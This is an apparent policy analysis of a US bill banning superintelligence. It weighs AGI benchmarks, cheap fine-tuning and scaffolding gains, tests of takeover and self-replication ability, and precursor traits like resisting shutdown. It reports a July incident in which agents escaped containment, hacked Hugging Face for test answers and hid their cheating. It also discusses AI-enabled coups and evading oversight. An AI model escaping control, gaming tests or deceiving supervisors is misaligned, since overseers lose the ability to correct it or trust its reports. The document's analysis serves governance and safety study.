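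The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave GPT-5's total as 58 percent, a small difference that doesn't affect the pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues present the same results on the project's website, which has no scores for newer models. The scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, since OpenAI has released much newer models, including Astra. In October 2025, Khoja, who had worked on the definition, estimated a 50 percent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

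GPT-5 matched a well-educated adult in two domains if "match" means full marks, or in five if half marks are enough. Either way, it fell short of "most" domains in 2025, although five might still amount to "a broad range."

The test is less useful for deciding whether a system *exceeds* humans, because a domain score can't go above 10. Khoja and Hiscott wrote that models like GPT-5 have far more knowledge than any human, yet GPT-5 got 9 points for general knowledge, one fewer than a well-educated adult would get. Testers could use the ten domains to enforce a law that uses the word "match," but enforcing one that uses "exceeds" would require tests that can measure performance above the human level.

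The well-educated adult in the definition is also unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every ability they test, which is more than a college degree implies. Many real adults would presumably score lower. But the baseline does not combine the knowledge of all educated people into one superhuman standard. It lies somewhere between the median adult and the panel of specialists.

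Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed another framework based on human cognitive abilities in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, and warned that the lack of a clear framework could hinder responsible governance. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in March, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, and launched a hackathon to build tests for it. A regulator applying the first prong today would have several competing frameworks but no agreed test.

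### Uneven ability and the choice of weights

It is hard to give a single verdict on whether an AI system outperforms humans, because AI abilities are uneven. Researchers call them "jagged," meaning that a system can be superhuman at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. Even small differences in how a task is presented can matter. Khoja and Hiscott reported that top models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, when they saw the puzzles as images. When given text descriptions of the same puzzles, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Whether they exceed humans at the test therefore depends on whether interpreting the images counts as part of the task.

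The overall result for such a profile depends on how testers combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues weight them equally but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a total can mislead, because a system could score 90 percent overall and zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, kept the domain scores and changed the averaging. The formula is the generalized mean:

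score = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores in percent, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores.

GPT-5's published average was 58 percent. Fourati recalculated it and got 50 percent at p = 0.5, 16 percent at p = 0 (the geometric mean) and zero at p = −1. Averaging over the whole range from −1 to 1 gave 24 percent. The 16 percent is partly an artifact, because a geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, and Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. Fourati prefers the 24 percent and notes that it is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test, where two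 versions scored about 18 and 10 percent. This is weak support, since there is no reason a percentage on one set of puzzles should equal a percentage of general intelligence. The calculation does show that GPT-5 was either more than halfway to AGI or far from it, depending on how the scores are averaged.

"Most domains" is a different rule, which counts how many domains a system wins and ignores how much it wins by or how badly it loses. A system could pass by narrowly winning six domains, even if it scored zero in the other four. Winning five by an enormous margin and narrowly losing the rest would not be enough. The result also depends on the weights. If the five domains in which the hypothetical system wins counted for 11 percent each instead of 10, it would exceed the median adult in 55 percent of mental ability, and a regulator could call that "most."

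Fourati argues that a system with no memory or perception can't be general, however high its average score. That argument is persuasive for a definition of AGI, but a safety law has a different purpose, and a system that can't hear music may be just as dangerous as one that can. The bill's choice to ignore some failures is therefore defensible, but it makes what the bill bans differ more from what researchers mean by superintelligence.

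### Whether matching humans is superintelligence

Critics can object that "match" describes AGI, and the researchers' own definitions support this objection. *A Definition of AGI* uses the phrase "match or exceed" for AGI and lists superintelligence separately, under Bostrom's 2014 definition. In "Levels of AGI," three levels lie above competent AGI, and only the highest is superintelligence. Under both papers' definitions, the September 3 summary mislabels the systems to be banned.

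Supporters of the summary's wording can reply that speed and copying soon put a machine of merely human quality far ahead. Take a system exactly as good as a professional researcher. Suppose that it works ten times as fast, runs for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, and has 1,000 copies. In one year the copies would do

1,000 × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 42,000

researcher-years of work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the prospect as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," and the number of copies is what makes it a country. Bostrom's 2014 book supports the reply as well. It includes a speed form of superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, and a collective form, in which many lesser minds together vastly outperform any existing one.

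However, the figure of 42,000 overstates the advantage. Some work can't be sped up, because cells grow at their own pace and customers take time to respond. If a fifth of a project must proceed at human speed, even an infinitely fast system can finish it at most five times faster. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may repeat a mistake that a thousand different people would catch. The reply also holds only if the machine equals people in everything the work requires. The summary requires only a broad range, so it could cover systems that can't retain what they learn from one week to the next, and every copy of such a system would have the same limitation.

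The reply is still right that a machine that only equals humans in quality can achieve far more than they do. But this doesn't show that the law needs the word "match." If speed and copying count as performance, a fast human-level machine exceeds humans, so "exceeds" would be enough to ban it. If they don't count, "match" does extend the ban to that machine, but only by classifying as superintelligent a machine that is just as good as a person by the law's own measure.

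The introduced text, as reported, resolves part of the objection. It requires a system to exceed humans in most domains, so it excludes one that only equals them, provided that speed and copying don't count. It would also exclude the hypothetical system with five wins.

It does much less to separate superintelligence from AGI in practice, because AI systems' abilities are uneven. Under the ten-domain definition, AGI must reach the human level even in its weakest domain. By the time a system reaches that level in memory or vision, it will probably be far ahead of most people in knowledge, mathematics and writing, and so will exceed them in most domains. The ban could also apply before AGI arrives. A system that beat a well-educated adult in six domains and scored nothing in the other four would have an AGI score of 60 percent, three points above GPT-5's, and would still exceed humans in most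 domains. Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that the AI systems of the time weren't AGI because they were superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost everyone at others. Under the reported wording, a system could fail Todd's test for AGI and still legally count as superintelligent.

A higher baseline or a minimum margin would address the objection better than the change of verb. If the bill said "greatly exceeds," or compared systems with experts instead of "humans," a system that narrowly beat the average adult in six domains would not meet the first prong.

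## Systems that can easily be modified to qualify

The September 3 summary covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden performance, so a system could be illegal even if it does not currently perform at that level.

Judging by published accounts, the introduced text does not apply this clause to superintelligence or to precursor characteristics. Cappelletti, Stan and Roll Call omit it from their summaries of the superintelligence definition, though these are too brief to establish whether the bill omits it too. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) also omits it when describing the ban on precursor characteristics.

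The precursor rule also considers what a system could become, but it applies only if the system already has a certain trait. If a model can't automate AI research today but could after another day of training, the precursor rule as reported wouldn't apply until after that training. A modification clause would cover the model immediately.

### How much a finished model can gain

Fine-tuning can be cheap. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 specialized chips, which would cost about $14 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 27 to 50 percent.

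The rule of thumb for training compute shows how small the change was. Alibaba's model has about 32.5 billion parameters and learned from about 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.25 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

Sixteen chips running at full speed for 26 minutes can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, which is 0.0007 percent of the operations used in the original training. But the competition has only 30 questions, so the gain is seven more correct answers. The worked solutions also came from a Google model, and the $14 doesn't include what Google spent to build that model.

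With more computing time, developers can improve a model without a stronger one to copy from. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained its base model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and that the model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. According to DeepSeek's later figures, this training took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of the 2.8 million used for the base model.

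Developers can also improve a system without changing its parameters by spending more computation on each answer. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's score from 50 to 57 percent by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning. DeepSeek had its model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score from 71 to 86.7 percent but used roughly 64 times as much computation per question.

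Scaffolding can matter as much as training. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own software while the underlying model stayed fixed. The share of real programming problems it solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Tools also improve results. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, the company reported that it scored 25.4 percent without tools and 38.6 percent with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A version that ran several agents in parallel scored 44.4 percent.

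The evidence on combining copies is more mixed. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that a lead model directing several helpers beat a single model by 90.2 percent on its internal research test, while using roughly four times as much text. But Kim, Gu and colleagues found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) that teams did better only on some kinds of work. On financial analysis, which agents can divide among themselves, a coordinated team did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every team arrangement they tried did 39 to 70 percent worse.

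These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and nearly every experiment measured only one kind of work, such as mathematics or programming. The first prong requires good performance across many kinds. If a system already outperforms people at mathematics but has a worse memory than they do, doubling its mathematics score doesn't bring it closer to meeting that requirement. So the results don't show that anyone can easily turn an ordinary model into one that outperforms humans across many kinds of work.

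Easy modifications matter much more for a system near the threshold. The hypothetical system that beats the median adult in five of ten domains needs only one more to qualify. It ties with the median adult on working memory, so an easy modification that slightly improved its working memory would be enough.

### What "easily" could mean

Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't define "easily" or say who would make the change. Google could easily pay for a $5 million training run, but a graduate student couldn't. If the test is whether *anyone* could easily modify a system to qualify, every system would be judged by what the richest laboratory could do. If the test is whether an ordinary user could, a company could keep a system just below the limit, as long as the remaining modification was too expensive for ordinary users.

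American gun law has a similar problem, because it covers some objects that a person can "readily" convert into working firearms. In a 2022 rule, the federal firearms bureau listed eight factors for deciding what "readily" means, including time, expertise, equipment and expense. The Supreme Court upheld the rule against a broad challenge in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). A novice took 21 minutes to turn one of the kits in that case into a gun.

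A court could borrow those factors for AI, but they would often conflict. The fine-tuning by Muennighoff and colleagues took little money or time, but the team needed skill to select its 1,000 problems from about 59,000 candidates. Publishing the data and code made the change easier, because others could then repeat the work without that skill. The factors are also harder to apply to AI because developers often can't tell what a round of training will add until they have done it, whereas a gun kit has a known finished form.

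The easiest measure to put in a statute is the compute used for a modification as a share of the original training compute. The European Commission used this measure in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which explain who has duties under the European Union's AI Act. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For models in the Act's highest-risk class, that threshold is 10^25 operations.

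A company can do this calculation before it starts, which is a great advantage over the word "easily." But the rule would predict gains in ability poorly. DeepSeek's additional training used less than 4 percent of the original chip time and more than quadrupled a mathematics score, yet it would fall far below the European threshold. New scaffolding can also improve a system's abilities without using any training compute.

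The Commission's rule also serves a different purpose, which is to decide when someone who has made a large modification to a model takes on a provider's duties. The American clause would make the original model illegal if someone could make it qualify with a small modification.

Congress could still use the fraction as an upper limit, calling a change easy if it needs less than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that would include changes of up to 3.3 × 10^24. A single chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 2.3 million hours for that much work. At $2 an hour, that would cost around $4.6 million, which few people would call easy. The limit would also rise with the original model's compute, so more expensive changes would count as easy for more expensive models. A fixed limit in dollars or operations would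 avoid this, but Congress would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

### Three systems below the line

*Open-weight* models are the hardest case because their developers publish the parameters, which anyone can download and retrain. Suppose a company publishes a model in March that wins five of the ten domains, and nobody knows a cheap way to make it win a sixth. In September, an unconnected team publishes a method that does so for $20. Every copy of the March model could then easily be modified to qualify, so every copy would become superintelligence under the clause, even though its parameters hadn't changed. The company could take down its own copy, but it couldn't recall the others. On a literal reading, anyone still running the original on a laptop would be deploying superintelligence.

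A publisher can test for some of this in advance. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the trained models still fell short of o3, an OpenAI model already available to the public. But such a test covers only the methods that the testers know and can afford, not those invented later.

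Developers can also make a model harder to change. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then remained resistant to fine-tuning on the subject for as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Filtering the data is a good defense against one dangerous subject, but it wouldn't help much with the first prong, which concerns general performance, because a developer can't leave out general ability without building a worse model.

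The clause works much better for a company's unreleased model with its tools switched off. Suppose the hypothetical system exceeds humans in its sixth domain only when it can use a search engine. Turning on the search engine takes seconds and no special skill, so the change is easy by any measure. Without the clause, the company could argue that the system as it stands doesn't exceed humans in most domains. A prosecutor might answer that "system" includes the tools built for it, but the clause would make that argument unnecessary.

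A third company has a model that falls just short of the Act's definition of superintelligence, and the next routine round of training would make it qualify. The company already has the staff, chips and budget, so the change is easy for it, even if it costs millions. But nobody can be sure beforehand what that training will achieve. A prosecutor would have to rely on the results of earlier rounds, or on an experiment that, if it succeeded, would create the banned system.

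The clause also has no obvious stopping point. If one more round of training is an easy modification, two rounds may be as well, and a model ten rounds short of the threshold might qualify through ten easy steps. The clause needs some limit on the total change. Otherwise it could cover systems that perform far below the level named in the definition, and the threshold would fall every time training improved.

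### Who should answer for the change

The best argument for the clause is that a ban on only finished systems would encourage companies to build unfinished ones. A company could stop one easy step short, store the system and complete it in an afternoon. It could also sell the model and leave a customer to add the missing software. The law is meant to prevent superintelligence from being built, but the system would already exist by the time anyone could prove that it exceeded humans.

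In the summary, Sanders and Casar also propose penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and the pause. A company that stopped just short of a qualifying system, planning to finish it later, would clearly be a target even if the definition didn't mention modification. The modification clause mainly adds coverage of people who had no such plan, including the publisher in the open-weight case.

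The strongest objection to covering systems that can easily be modified to qualify is that a company selling a lawful model would be answerable for a change it didn't make or want and perhaps couldn't foresee. How much the company must know to commit a crime is a separate question, but even a civil ban would leave it unsure whether it could release a model that comes close to qualifying. Small developers would probably suffer most, because they can't afford to test every way of improving a model before they release it.

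The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), puts some of the responsibility on the person who modifies a system. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. The same definition also covers whoever designs or produces the system, and releasing an open-source system counts as deploying it. Both the original maker and the modifier would have to submit to testing, which is a much lighter burden than a ban. "Substantially" is no clearer than "easily," but it describes a change that somebody has already made, which a court can examine.

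Making only the modifier responsible would be fairer to publishers, but it would work worst for published models, where prevention matters most. The government can order a company to stop if its unreleased model turns out to be easy to modify into one that qualifies, but once that model is on thousands of private computers, punishing the first person who modifies it doesn't remove the other copies. This is a serious argument for holding publishers to account before release. A fairer clause would judge a model by the methods publicly known on the day of release and set a limit on the cost of the modification. Publishers could then check whether a release was legal before making it, though the law would miss any cheap method discovered later.

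## The second prong: the ability to disempower humanity

In the September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar, the second prong covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity. The introduced text, as reported, refers to humanity's destruction. Nearly every word of this prong needs interpretation, although it looks plainer than the first prong's comparison with humans.

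### What the words require

"Sufficient" is the hardest. No plan to take power from humanity could be certain to work, so the word must refer to some chance of success, and that chance depends on the system's circumstances:

ability = P(success | the system tries, in circumstances E)

The vertical bar means "given that," and E covers the system's tools, its access, and the resistance it would meet. To apply the test, a regulator needs a minimum probability and a description of E. The summary gives neither, and no press account of the introduced text mentions either.

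The second prong depends only on a system's ability to disempower humanity, but the danger also depends on how likely the system is to try. The danger is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it would succeed. Suppose system A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever trying and a 1 in 2 chance of succeeding if it does, while system B has a 1 in 2 chance of trying and a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. Both pose the same danger, 1 in 2,000. If "sufficient" meant a 10 percent chance of success, the second prong would ban A and allow B.

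The prong therefore covers what a system can do, whatever its goals or record. It would ban an obedient system with that ability but not a rebellious system without it. The sponsors described their target differently. In the September 3 announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders proposed to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control," and Casar spoke of AI "too powerful to control." A law based on control would exempt system A if its developer could show that it always obeys. There is good reason to refuse that exemption, because obedience is hard to verify and a thief or a new owner could retrain the system or give it different orders.

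"Plan and execute" requires a system to have both abilities. A chatbot that could write a workable strategy for taking over the world but couldn't carry out the first step would fall outside the prong. So would a simple program set to launch every nuclear missile on earth in response to a preset trigger, because it could execute the destruction but not plan it. Such a program plainly ought to be illegal, but it would be odd to call it superintelligence.

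"Destruction" of humanity is a very high threshold. Roll Call reported that Sanders feared a catastrophe on the scale of the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic, and saw dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2 percent of the world's population. Even a disaster ten times as deadly wouldn't destroy humanity in any ordinary sense, so the prong leaves out most of the catastrophes Sanders cited as reasons for the bill.

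"Disempowerment" has no settled legal meaning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is a standard statement of the worry and describes AI permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity. The summary doesn't specify whether the loss of power must be permanent or how many people it must affect. A system that could shut down the world's power grids for a week might therefore qualify, and so might one that could take over a single country.

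American courts often interpret an ambiguous word by the words around it, which could resolve some of the uncertainty about "disempowerment." In the introduced text, as reported, the term appears beside "destruction," which suggests something comparably total and lasting. In the summary, it appears beside the clause about "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government," which suggests something much smaller. If the sponsors dropped that clause and added "destruction," both changes raised the threshold.

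Neither version sets a minimum level of general intelligence. A system that far outdid people at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning might qualify even if it were worse than the median adult in most of the ten domains of mental ability. It couldn't be very narrow, though, because armies, governments and companies would adapt once they noticed it trying to take power, and a system with only one skill would probably then fail.

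### Accomplices, weapons and slow decline

A system might be able to disempower humanity only with human help. Generals can be capable of coups even though nearly every coup has needed accomplices, and it seems reasonable to count any help the system could get for itself by paying, persuading or deceiving people. Help that the tester assumes is different, because much of the ability belongs to the helper if, for example, the plan works only when a submarine commander happens to volunteer.

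The same distinction applies to a system that could disempower humanity only with control of weapons, power grids or banks. Given enough missiles, almost any system capable of simple planning would qualify, so the test has to be limited to the access that a system has or could obtain. But then a model that is legal in a laboratory could become superintelligence when an army connects it to its arsenal, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. That result is sensible if "system" includes whatever the model is connected to, but it is harsh on a developer who had no part in the army's decision. The summary's clause on easy modification doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to the first prong.

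Specialized biological design tools are a harder case, because they may contribute to a catastrophe without being able to carry one out. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. The researchers chose the starting virus, filtered the designs, made the DNA and ran the tests. A similar tool for human viruses might help someone kill millions of people, but it wouldn't plan or execute anything, so the second prong wouldn't cover it alone. Only the bill's separate restriction on weapons uplift would apply. If a company connected the tool to an agent that could order DNA and hire a laboratory, the second prong might cover the combination.

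A system could also help a small group seize a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI removes an old safeguard, the need for would-be dictators to win the cooperation of soldiers and officials, because AI systems loyal to one leader could do their work instead. The second prong doesn't depend on whose goals a system serves, so obeying the plotters wouldn't exempt it. The size of the takeover matters much more, because overthrowing a single government may not satisfy the prong without the summary's clause about the US government.

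Even a worldwide dictatorship would raise the question of whether humanity had been disempowered, because the dictators would be human. A defendant could argue that humanity had concentrated its power rather than lost it. This seems a poor reading, because eight billion people with no say over their future are disempowered whether a machine or a small group of humans rules them. The sponsors could remove the doubt by writing "nearly all people."

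Human influence might also decline without any system planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and consent. If AI takes over more of that work, institutions would depend less on people and could stop serving them, even if every system did what its owner asked. The second prong would never apply, because no single system would be able to plan and execute the outcome. The first prong might do more to prevent this decline, because systems good enough to make people dispensable would probably outperform them at most cognitive tasks.

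### Inferring an ability that nobody can test

Nobody can directly test whether an AI system could disempower humanity, because the system could pass only by doing it. Testers can run simulations, but a simulated government doesn't resist as a real one would. A regulator would have to infer the ability from whether the system can do smaller things, such as break into computers, copy itself, deceive people, earn money and follow a plan for months.

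Testing a system's skills is a much better way to show that it can't take power than to show that it can. If taking power requires a skill that the system lacks, the system can't take power. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which describes 16 tests built by Google DeepMind researchers. Five test a model's ability to get around oversight, and eleven test its understanding of itself and its surroundings. They argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals of its own). The models they tested in 2025 showed no worrying level of either ability. But a model that passes all 16 has met only some of the conditions for taking power, and the tests don't show whether it could meet the rest.

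Combining component scores is also risky. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which must work, and the system has the same chance at every step:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A seemingly modest improvement on each test can make a plan that would almost certainly fail likely to succeed. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the system gets one attempt at each. With a second attempt at every step, the 90 percent system would have a 99 percent chance at each and a 90 percent chance overall. Real opponents would lower the figure by cutting off the system once it failed. A regulator could therefore use the same test results to defend very different estimates.

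*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested whether models could copy themselves across the internet without help by dividing that ability into 20 families of tasks, such as renting computers and stealing a model's parameters. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when given the hardest versions. The team judged that the models could do many of the necessary tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves unaided. The results are old, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger, but a regulator could not have determined from the scores when success on separate tasks would amount to the ability to self-replicate.

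A system might also conceal what it can do, and one capable of disempowering humanity would presumably be good at that. In the July incident at OpenAI that the sponsors cite, agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios. They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The agents combined several of the component abilities without being told to, but they were after test answers and hacked one company. The episode is strong evidence that developers can lose control of agents for a while, but we can't infer much from it about whether those agents could have defeated a government trying to stop them.

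The broadest expert assessment is the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February 2026. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. To cause this, systems would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at the level needed to cause a loss of control. They also reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

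That conclusion is good evidence that no system met the second prong at the start of 2026, because systems that can't permanently escape human control can hardly disempower humanity. It is much weaker evidence about December, because it came before the July incident and METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before.

### Comparable thresholds in Europe, California and the companies

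Regulators and developers have already written rules about losing control of AI, with thresholds that are easier to apply. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which are both company policies.

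| Document | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The company assesses the risk and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| SB 53 | A foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, including by evading its developer's or user's control | Large developers publish how they manage the risk, and developers report serious incidents |
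| OpenAI, "Critical" level for self-improvement | A superhuman AI research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Development stops until adequate safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, first level for "instrumental reasoning" | Enough awareness of its situation and enough stealth that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | The company suggests automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning |

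None of these thresholds requires anyone to decide whether a system could disempower humanity. The European definition covers a loss of control of any size, and the code directs companies to assess a model's capabilities, its *propensities* (what it tends to do) and its *affordances* (the tools and access it has) separately. Separating them would resolve some of the hard cases. A capable model that tends to resist correction is a greater risk than an equally capable one that doesn't, and connecting either to an arsenal changes the assessment. The American bill uses the single word "capabilities" for all three.

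California's threshold is numerical, so people can at least argue about the same standard. Fifty casualties is a tiny fraction of humanity, but meeting that threshold mostly leads to paperwork. The Sanders–Casar bill permanently bans systems that meet its definition and punishes violations with prison, so a much higher threshold makes sense. Using California's figure would ban many systems whose risks could be managed.

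OpenAI's framework sets firm levels only for risks that meet several criteria, including that the company can measure them. It puts autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards in a separate group for further research, without such levels. Those abilities are among the most likely components of a takeover, and in 2025 OpenAI, a leading developer, did not think it was ready to set thresholds for them.

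Google DeepMind's safeguards apply when the company "cannot rule out" serious harm, so uncertainty is enough to trigger them. In a criminal trial under the Sanders–Casar bill, uncertainty would instead help the defendant, because prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Whether the test belongs in the law

Supporters of the second prong can argue that it describes the harm the law exists to prevent, while the first prong uses performance as a poor proxy for danger. The bill's list of precursor traits covers hacking, weapons uplift and deception, which are routes to disaster that the drafters foresaw. A test of the final ability also covers routes they did not foresee. Some of the people building the technology also fear this outcome. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quoted Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer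 speaking in a personal capacity, who called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely result of the present course.

Reason objected that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This objection is weak against the second prong. If humanity lost power, no court would be left to prosecute anyone, so a law against this harm has to apply before it happens. The sponsors compare the bill's prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and the law on those weapons also applies before one is used.

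The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the ability to disempower humanity is harder to prove. Inspectors can identify a bomb by its material and design, but nobody can tell from a model's parameters whether it could disempower humanity. If "sufficient" means that success is likely, the government may be unable to prove its case until the system has disempowered humanity. If a remote chance is enough, almost any capable model could be banned on the basis of speculation. For example, a model can write persuasive messages, which could recruit followers, who could sabotage a power station, and so on. Each step is possible, but the probability of all of them happening might be one in a million.

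A criminal court would probably be more likely to let a dangerous system go than to condemn a safe one, because its standard of proof is high. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence might make the opposite mistake and destroy a safe system. The summary gives it the job of supervising the destruction of superintelligence, and an agency could act on weaker evidence than a jury needs. A cautious official would also lean toward destruction, because wrongly destroying a model would cost its owner billions of dollars, but wrongly sparing one might be impossible to correct.

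Congress could reduce both problems by separating the finding about a model's abilities from the crime. The developer of a very capable model would have to show that the model lacks at least one ability it would need to disempower humanity. If the developer couldn't, the department would order work on the model to stop, and only people who defied the order would face prison. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that someone disobeyed, which is an ordinary factual question. Some harmless models would also be blocked, because a developer may be unable to prove that a model lacks an ability even when that is true. This would happen more often as models improved, because failing certain tests now serves as the proof, and each new generation would fail fewer of them.

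## The wider restrictions: precursor traits and training compute

The ban on precursor characteristics and the pause both apply to systems that perform far below human level and couldn't disempower anyone, so they probably restrict many more systems than the definition of superintelligence covers.

### The six precursor characteristics

Reason and Roll Call together identify five of the six traits in the introduced text. The sixth is probably resistance to being switched off, since the September 3 announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed subverting shutdown commands among the abilities the bill would ban.

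| Trait | What it means | What a broad reading might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | The system does AI researchers' work or makes them much faster | A coding agent that writes and runs experiments |
| Hacking | The system gets past restrictions to break into computers | A tool that finds security flaws for defenders |
| Weapons uplift | The system helps someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A drug-discovery model |
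| Deception | The system leads people to believe something false | A poker program that bluffs |
| Self-modification | The system changes its own functions | A spam filter that retrains itself on users' corrections |
| Resisting shutdown (probable) | The system blocks or evades an order to switch it off | An agent that disables a script meant to stop it |

Reason quotes the bill on the first trait, which a system has if it can "automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development. The descriptions of the other traits come from journalists and the sponsors, and the bill's exact wording could make those traits narrower.

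Hacking ability is hard to separate from the ability to defend computers. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws DARPA had planted and repaired 43. A system that finds flaws this well could presumably help someone exploit them. The sponsors describe the trait as the ability to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers," which might exempt a tool used only with the owner's permission. But the trait concerns what a system can do, and most such tools would work just as well without permission.

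*Uplift* is the difference a system makes to someone who already has other sources of help:

uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success without it)

Even a chemistry textbook provides a little uplift by this measure, so the trait needs a minimum threshold, but Roll Call's account doesn't mention one. The trait also covers small, specialized models. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that a drug-discovery model proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours when they set it to look for toxic ones. Someone would still have to make the substances, but the reported trait refers to design. Of the six traits, this one has the best case for an outright ban, because the harm could be enormous and wouldn't require a system with any other ability.

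A broad reading of deception would cover nearly every chatbot. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona. Judges who chatted with both the model and a real person took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. The model was deceiving judges as the researchers had asked, which is very different from misleading its own supervisors. Limiting the trait to misleading supervisors would fit the bill's purpose much better.

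The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* rewrote its own software, so it literally modified its own functions. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill refers only to changes that might escape human control. Roll Call's description of the Sanders–Casar trait has no such limit, though a short news report could easily leave one out.

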